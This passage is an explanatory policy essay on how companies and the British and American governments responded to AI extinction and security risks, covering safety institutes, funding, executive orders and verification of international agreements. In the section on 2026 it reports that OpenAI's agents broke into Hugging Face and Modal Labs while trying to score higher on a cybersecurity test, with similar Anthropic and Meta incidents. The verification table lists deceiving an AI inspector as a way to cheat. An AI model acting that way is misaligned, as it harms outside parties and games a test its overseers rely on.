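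Anthropic also took some steps alone. It delayed the first stage of training for its next generation of models from November to January, and promised to extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety. According to *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026), the company was moving more than 100 staff to alignment, security and safeguards, including several senior capabilities leaders. It had also begun waiting 14 days before using any frontier-advancing model to improve later models.

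These steps are a large enough sacrifice to count as evidence of concern. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He said no incident had prompted the delay, so it looks more like a company acting on its beliefs than OpenAI's pause that summer did. The delay may still have little effect on the danger. In Lifland's model, it postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because research continues in the meantime, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. If Anthropic kept the 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress, it would delay the automation of AI research by about two weeks.

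A few weeks earlier, METR had estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as the year before, largely because AI was helping. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day Amodei announced the six-week delay, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Other news may have moved the price, but shareholders did not treat the delay as a serious loss.

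### "Not a safe AI company"

Anthropic sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026, raising more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion (Hiscott and Hendrycks 2026, *AISN #86*). The day before, the Center for AI Safety had published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which says that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". It accuses the company of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control. It also says that Anthropic uses its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff, has "quietly weakened its safety pledges", and has lobbied for rules that serve its own interests.

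More than 1,000 people had signed within a week, including Nate Soares of MIRI, who thinks superintelligence would kill everyone, and Guillaume Verdon, who campaigns for faster technological progress. People who disagree this much about the danger can still agree that Anthropic's conduct does not match its warnings. Geoffrey Irving of Resolution also criticised the company by signing, even though his organisation receives funding from Coefficient Giving, whose backers reportedly hold a stake in Anthropic.

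The accusation is strongest if Anthropic's reputation makes the race faster. Researchers who would refuse to work for an ordinary AI company may join one they consider responsible, and officials may regulate less if they think careful people are in charge. In the earlier example, m would then be high because the company seems safe. Anthropic announced the February revision publicly, so "quietly" is unfair, but "weakened" is accurate.

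Anthropic's best defence is that the signatories compare it with an ideal company rather than with the company that would replace it. A developer can be unsafe by any reasonable standard and still be safer than its rivals. Amodei does not claim that the danger is under control, and his colleague Evan Hubinger has conceded that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Some people treated even that admission as "fear marketing" before the share sale, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Anthropic cannot clear itself through public statements if others treat its warnings as hype and its reassurances as deception.

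### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when companies shape rules to protect themselves from competition. According to VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, criticized Amodei's November plan as regulatory capture. A company worth over a trillion dollars can afford risk assessments, outside tests and resident evaluators more easily than a new company can. Some supporters of regulation are also suspicious. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, wants AI regulated but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design the solution.

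Parts of the plan do not suit a company seeking protection. Amodei would let the government block Anthropic's own models. He thinks states should be free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and that complying with the new rules should not shield companies from lawsuits. The waiting period's effect on competition depends on which models it would cover, which he did not specify. If it applied only to models better than any already in use, it would slow the leader and let others catch up. If every frontier developer had to wait with each new model, the leading companies would tend to keep their places.

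*David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reported that Sacks had also asked in September why AI companies needed the government's permission to slow down. A company does not need permission to slow down alone, as Anthropic's delay shows. But competitors that agree to slow down together may break antitrust law, and a company that slows down alone may lose its lead to a less careful one. Every company in the race can give this answer, including the careless ones, so an outsider can judge it only by what a company does when caution would set it back. Anthropic's record there is mixed. In February it gave up its promise to pause, and in November it delayed a training run.

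## Britain and the United States, 2023–2026

Unlike a single company, a government can hold every developer in its territory to the same rule. In the autumn of 2023, Britain and the United States announced institutes to test the most capable AI models for danger, within a week of each other. By late 2026 the British institute had been renamed and had survived a change of government, and ministers had just promised it more money. A new US administration had removed the word "safety" from its institute's name, then expanded the testing of models because of the damage they could do to computer networks.

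### Unlikely but extreme

Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, described the dangers of AI in a speech on 26 October 2023, a week before he hosted an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park (Sunak, 2023, *Prime Minister's speech on AI*). He quoted the extinction statement that the heads of AI companies had signed that May, and said that humanity could lose control of AI completely in "the most unlikely but extreme cases". He added that people did not need to be "losing sleep" over this yet, and that some experts thought it would never happen.

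Sunak gave no probability, but his two messages are compatible. Suppose the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade is 1 in 1,000. One person might reasonably ignore a risk of that size, but for a country of 68 million people it means an expected loss of 68,000 lives. Sunak said that his government had already invested £100 million in a taskforce on AI safety. Jones values a life at $10 million (about £7.5 million). At that value, the spending is justified if it saves about 13 British lives on average, which requires lowering the risk of extinction by about 1 in 5 million.

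Sunak also justified the spending by saying that AI companies should not mark "their own homework", that only governments could properly assess risks to national security, and that leading the world in safe AI would attract jobs and investment. In the same speech he promised almost £1 billion for a supercomputer and another £100 million for using AI to find medical treatments. He declined to "rush to regulate", so the new institute would need the companies' consent to test their models.

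The British government announced the £100 million in April 2023, a month before the statement on extinction risk from AI, for a taskforce meant to help Britain build and adopt AI as well as make it safe. Warnings about extinction that spring and summer probably did more to change the purpose of the money than to increase the amount.

### A new government and a new name

Labour won the general election of July 2024. Within weeks it shelved £1.3 billion of computing projects that the Conservatives had announced, including a supercomputer in Edinburgh, but it kept the AI Safety Institute.

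In February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Kyle said that its work would not change, though it would concentrate on dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute had more than 100 technical staff at about that time, and its job advertisements gave its funding as £66 million a year. The initial £100 million had been for several years' work, so the annual funding suggests that the institute had become an established part of government.

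The institute still tests models only by agreement with their developers. In April 2026 it evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos and showed that the model could exploit security weaknesses, according to ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*. Liz Kendall, by then the technology secretary, said that many other countries wanted to learn from the institute. *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, by tomsmilton, says that the institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive Mythos for safety testing. A minister who doubted that AI could cause extinction would still have had a reason to keep funding the institute, because it gave Britain influence that few other countries had.

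The next large increase came in October 2026, under a new Labour prime minister, Andy Burnham. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for the institute. If that money covers three years, it adds £40 million a year, or about 60 per cent of the 2025 budget. The package also included £165 million for defences against biological threats and £130 million for two cybersecurity programmes. The Treasury argued that the economy would gain from AI only if services and businesses could withstand "cyber, biological and emerging AI-enabled threats". Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* linked the announcement to the security breaches that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had caused during tests.

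Burnham's own warning about losing control of AI came five weeks after the funding. On 29 November the institute told him in a letter that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that this appeared to be speeding up development. Burnham read parts of the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day (Byrne, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026). The institute also reported that current safety methods had "significant limitations" and that nobody had reliable proof they would work on more powerful systems (The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). Burnham said that people must always keep control of AI and called for a G20 agreement in 2027.

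In this case, spending influenced belief. Sunak's government set up the AI Safety Institute partly because company heads had warned of extinction, and three years later the institute's staff were giving another prime minister reasons to worry. They may be right, since they have tested the models. But the institute also benefits when ministers take the danger seriously, so its warnings are more credible when it publishes the test results behind them.

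### The Alignment Project

Britain's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, the country's largest programme of alignment research, in July 2025, five months after dropping "Safety" from its name. The project began with more than £15 million, and its first backers included the Canadian AI Safety Institute, the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. The government called alignment "one of the most urgent technical challenges of our time", according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*.

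The project offers researchers grants, typically between £50,000 and £1 million, along with computing power and advice from scientists at the AI Security Institute. It also arranges venture capital for companies that want to sell alignment tools. In February 2026 the institute announced the first 60 grants and another £12 million, bringing the fund to £27 million.

The Alignment Project looks for ideas in fields from cognitive science to information theory, where many researchers have never worked on AI safety. CIFAR (2026), a Canadian research organisation, chose four projects that use game theory, statistics and physics, and gave each $165,000 for a year. Researchers might use game theory to show, for instance, whether two AI systems arguing opposite sides of a question before a human judge would do better by telling the truth. Learning theory is the study of when a system that behaves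 well on its training examples will also behave well on new ones. Such theoretical work needs few chips, so it suits a fund whose average grant would not cover the cost of training a frontier model.

Part of the £27 million is private money. OpenAI contributed about £5.6 million, nearly half of the February increase, and Microsoft also joined. The institute tests models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and both companies support its research fund. The grants go to outside researchers, so the companies are not paying for their own tests. Still, the institute has a reason to stay on good terms with them, particularly because it has no legal right to see their models. The government's dependence on the companies is growing. OpenAI and Anthropic will give Britain's new AI biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million in credits for using their models, twice what the government is spending on the laboratory.

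Spending on safety grew despite a change of government and of language, though ministers removed the work on bias. The new language may have protected the spending, since a "security" institute is easier to defend to people who find talk of extinction far-fetched.

### Ten million dollars

Four days after Sunak's speech, President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). It required developers of the largest models to report their safety test results to the government, a requirement that Britain had no power to impose. Two days later, the administration announced its own AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Congress gave it up to $10 million for its first year.

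That is about 3 cents for each American, while Britain's first £100 million came to about £1.50 for each Briton. Officials in both countries had heard the same warnings, and there is little sign that Biden's officials took them less seriously. The way each country sets its budget is a better explanation for the gap. A British prime minister with a majority can move money towards a favoured project, but the American institute needed Congress to vote for its funds.

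Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on the day he returned to office in January 2025. The next month Vice-President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". In June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that people had used "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security, and said that such standards would no longer limit innovators. The administration's *AI Action Plan* website describes the United States as "in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence".

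These officials argued that caution would help rivals and that regulation served political ends they disliked. None of them argued that the risk of extinction had fallen. A person with a high p(doom) could accept the argument about rivals, as Anthropic partly did when it dropped its promise to pause.

The US government's practice changed less than its language. The full Action Plan, published in July 2025, gave priority to AI evaluations, national security assessments and interpretability (research into how models work internally), according to AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*. A week before Britain launched The Alignment Project, the White House had called for similar funding, according to Transformer. CAISI continued to test models before release under voluntary agreements, a process set up under Biden, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). It concentrated on cyberattacks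 and on biological and chemical weapons, much as the British institute did.

| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Early funding | £100 million for the taskforce, 2023 | up to $10 million for the institute, 2024 |
| Legal duty on developers | none | reporting of safety tests, until January 2025 |
| Name since 2025 | AI Security Institute | Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
| Access to unreleased models | by agreement | by agreement |
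| Funding in 2026 | £120 million extra announced | a think tank proposed at least $84 million a year |

The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, made the proposal in the last row and also wanted CAISI to have 184 staff. The America First Policy Institute suggested giving CAISI $50 million to $100 million a year. Britain's £66 million is worth about $89 million, so either proposal would give the American centre roughly what the British one already had in 2025, though the United States has a far larger economy and most of the leading developers.

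### What moved Washington in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic previewed Mythos, a model that could find complicated software flaws and work out how to exploit them. Anthropic said Mythos had found thousands. The US government responded by restricting the model's deployment, according to the Institute for Progress. Administration officials who worried about such models argued for months with others who wanted to avoid burdening companies, according to A&O Shearman's *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity*.

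The result was an executive order that Trump signed on 2 June, after postponing a signing planned for May. The earlier draft asked developers to give the government access to certain models up to 90 days before release, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The signed order reduced this to 30 days.

Under the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), agencies had 60 days to develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. Participation is voluntary, and the order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence or permit. The White House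 provided no new money in the order, but asked officials to look for existing grant programmes that could pay for work on detecting software flaws.

The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) explains the order in terms of cyberattacks, critical infrastructure and American leadership, and the order itself does not contain the word "safety". According to Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026), the order gave no specifics on safety testing and let companies submit models voluntarily, which they could already do through the Commerce Department. The order's main effect may therefore have been to involve the NSA, which knows more about cyberattacks than CAISI but publishes less.

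Estimates of extinction risk cannot explain these changes. The median among AI researchers stayed at 5 per cent in surveys from 2016 to 2023, and nothing in the administration's stated reasons suggests that officials revised an estimate of their own between dropping "safety" in 2025 and signing the order a year later. Mythos explains the timing much better, since it appeared two months before the order and its abilities match the order's subject.

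The most famous incidents did not cause the order either, because they came later. OpenAI first disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July. Axios reported that OpenAI's agents, which also hacked a company called Modal Labs, were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar break-ins over the next two weeks. A demonstrated capability had already been enough to persuade the White House to act. Officials could measure the danger from Mythos and already had agencies to deal with it, whereas no department is responsible for preventing human extinction. NASA's asteroid budget similarly grew when the asteroid search served something the agency already wanted.

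The July incidents increased the pressure for stronger rules. In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, Jake Taylor (2026), who set up CAISI, argued that the government should check powerful systems against public safety benchmarks rather than the classified tests in the June order. Secrecy makes it harder for attackers or developers to prepare for a test, but it prevents outside experts from finding mistakes in it. By the end of July, members of Congress had proposed several bills. One, the FRONTIER Act, would require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The Institute for Progress points out that neither California's nor New York's AI law would have required OpenAI to disclose what its agents had done.

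### Present harms

When the British and American AI safety institutes agreed to work together in 2024, ITPro's *US and UK sign deal to steer global AI safety standards* reported widespread criticism that the British government was ignoring immediate problems because its institute concentrated on long-term existential threats. These critics argue that money, skilled staff and ministers' attention are limited, so a department that prepares for a hypothetical superintelligence will do less about biased hiring software or faked images.

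The history of the British institute partly supports them. In 2023 Sunak promised that it would examine everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks, and in 2025 Kyle removed bias from its priorities. But he moved the institute towards crime and national security, and part of that work deals with harms people already suffer, such as fraud and child sexual abuse. Bias also stopped being a priority in Washington, where Lutnick complained of censorship and Trump banned federal agencies from using models with "ideological biases". In both countries the change came as officials were talking less about extinction, so extinction talk probably did not cause it.

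Spending figures do not clearly show whether warnings of catastrophe drew money away from research on AI's other effects. The British package of October 2026 included £10 million a year to study how AI will change jobs, alongside much larger sums for security. A government can therefore fund both, but the Treasury might have spent more on the jobs research if nobody had warned of catastrophe. Testing this would require a comparison with a similar government that never heard the warnings.

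The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the claim about attention in three online experiments with 10,800 people, published in 2025. They showed some participants headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk and others headlines about its immediate effects or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which remained their greater concern. Officials dividing a fixed budget might respond differently from members of the public reading headlines, which are a mild influence. The critics may also be right about staff, even if they are wrong about money, because few people can test frontier models well and time they spend on loss of control is unavailable for work on discrimination.

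### Verifying an agreement

A week after OpenAI disclosed the break-ins, employees of the leading AI companies published the Pacing the Frontier letter. The signatories, who later numbered more than 1,300, included senior executives (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They warned that automated AI research might advance faster than people could understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (text reproduced by thezvi).

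The Institute for Progress examined their reasoning and found evidence that companies were automating more of their research, but it was less certain how far this would speed up progress or what risks it would bring. It still recommended preparing, mainly through measures that would be useful even if the danger proved small. It proposed that governments agree in advance on which kinds of automated research are too risky. Companies that reached this limit would move staff and chips to safety research or to new uses for existing models.

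Courts and inspectors could enforce such a limit within one country, but under a limit between countries, each government needs to know that the others are complying. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) argues that verification could let China and the United States cooperate on a wider range of risks, because each could be more confident that the other was keeping its commitments.

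Suppose an American official thinks that the risk of catastrophe is 10 per cent if the race continues, 5 per cent if both countries slow down, and 12 per cent if the United States slows down while China secretly continues. The official puts the chance of Chinese cheating at 90 per cent. An agreement without verification then carries a risk of

0.1 × 5% + 0.9 × 12% = 11.3 per cent

which is worse than racing. Now suppose that inspectors would catch three-quarters of any cheating early enough for the United States to resume the race at the original risk of 10 per cent. The figure becomes

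0.1 × 5% + 0.9 × (0.75 × 10% + 0.25 × 12%) = 9.95 per cent

which is slightly better than racing. If the prospect of being caught also reduced the chance of cheating to 50 per cent, the risk would fall to 7.75 per cent. The official would now support the agreement without having changed any estimate of how dangerous AI is. This is also the best answer to Bessent's claim that China will not pause, since a government that expects cheating has the most to gain from being able to detect it.

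The tools would have to show what a data centre is doing without revealing its owner's secrets. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* gives three examples of what a country might want to prove: that certain chips are only running models and not training them, that the model they are running has passed agreed tests, or that a training run is using the agreed code and data. The table lists the methods the Institute for Progress describes, with an obvious way to cheat each one.

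| Method | What it could reveal | How someone might cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Meters on equipment in data centres | whether the pattern of power use suggests training | make training look like ordinary use |
| Secure mechanisms inside chips | a trustworthy record of how each chip was used | tamper with the chip |
| Re-running a sample of the work | whether the reported computation really took place | keep forbidden work out of the sample |
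| An AI inspector that then wipes its memory | a short answer, such as "no breach" | deceive the inspector |
| Satellite images, records of chip sales and spying | large data centres that nobody declared | hide chips in many small sites |

Re-running a sample of jobs can be effective because a cheat does not know which ones inspectors will choose. If 1 per cent of jobs break the rules and inspectors re-run 100 at random, they have a 63 per cent chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of picking at least one forbidden job. If they re-run 300, the chance is 95 per cent. But this works only if the sample can include every job. A country with a secret data centre could pass every check at its declared sites, so the Institute for Progress also wants intelligence agencies to look for hidden chips.

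Automated AI research may be especially hard to detect. Much of it consists of AI agents reading, planning and writing code, which can look from outside a data centre like a model serving ordinary customers. A meter that distinguished training from other uses would miss this activity. Inspectors would need to know which model was running and what it was working on, and companies guard that information closely.

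The Institute for Progress reports that, on some optimistic counts, barely 50 people worldwide work on the technical side of AI verification. tomsmilton counts only about 15 full-time engineers and estimates that less than £15 million, and perhaps as little as £5 million, has ever gone into verification research for international agreements. tomsmilton, who runs Amodo, a Sheffield company that develops verification tools, has an interest in low figures because the company would benefit from public funding. But even £15 million from all sources would be no more than The Alignment Project's initial funding. Governments have provided only part of the money, including funding for a team that tries to defeat the methods tested by Lucid Computing, a start-up.

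Nuclear verification had far more government support than AI verification has had. In the 1960s the US government ran Project Vela to detect Soviet weapons tests, and in 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union jointly tested their verification methods at each other's test sites. For AI, the Institute for Progress wants CAISI to lead a consortium with industry and the Pentagon's research agency to fund prototypes. A cluster of chips suitable for experiments could cost tens of millions of dollars, possibly more than the AI verification field has ever spent. In August 2026 tomsmilton urged the British government to set up a verification team in the AI Security Institute, and suggested that even £10 million would put Britain in the lead. Two months later, none of the four security programmes in the Treasury's package was specifically for verification, though the AI Security Institute could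 spend some of its £120 million on it.
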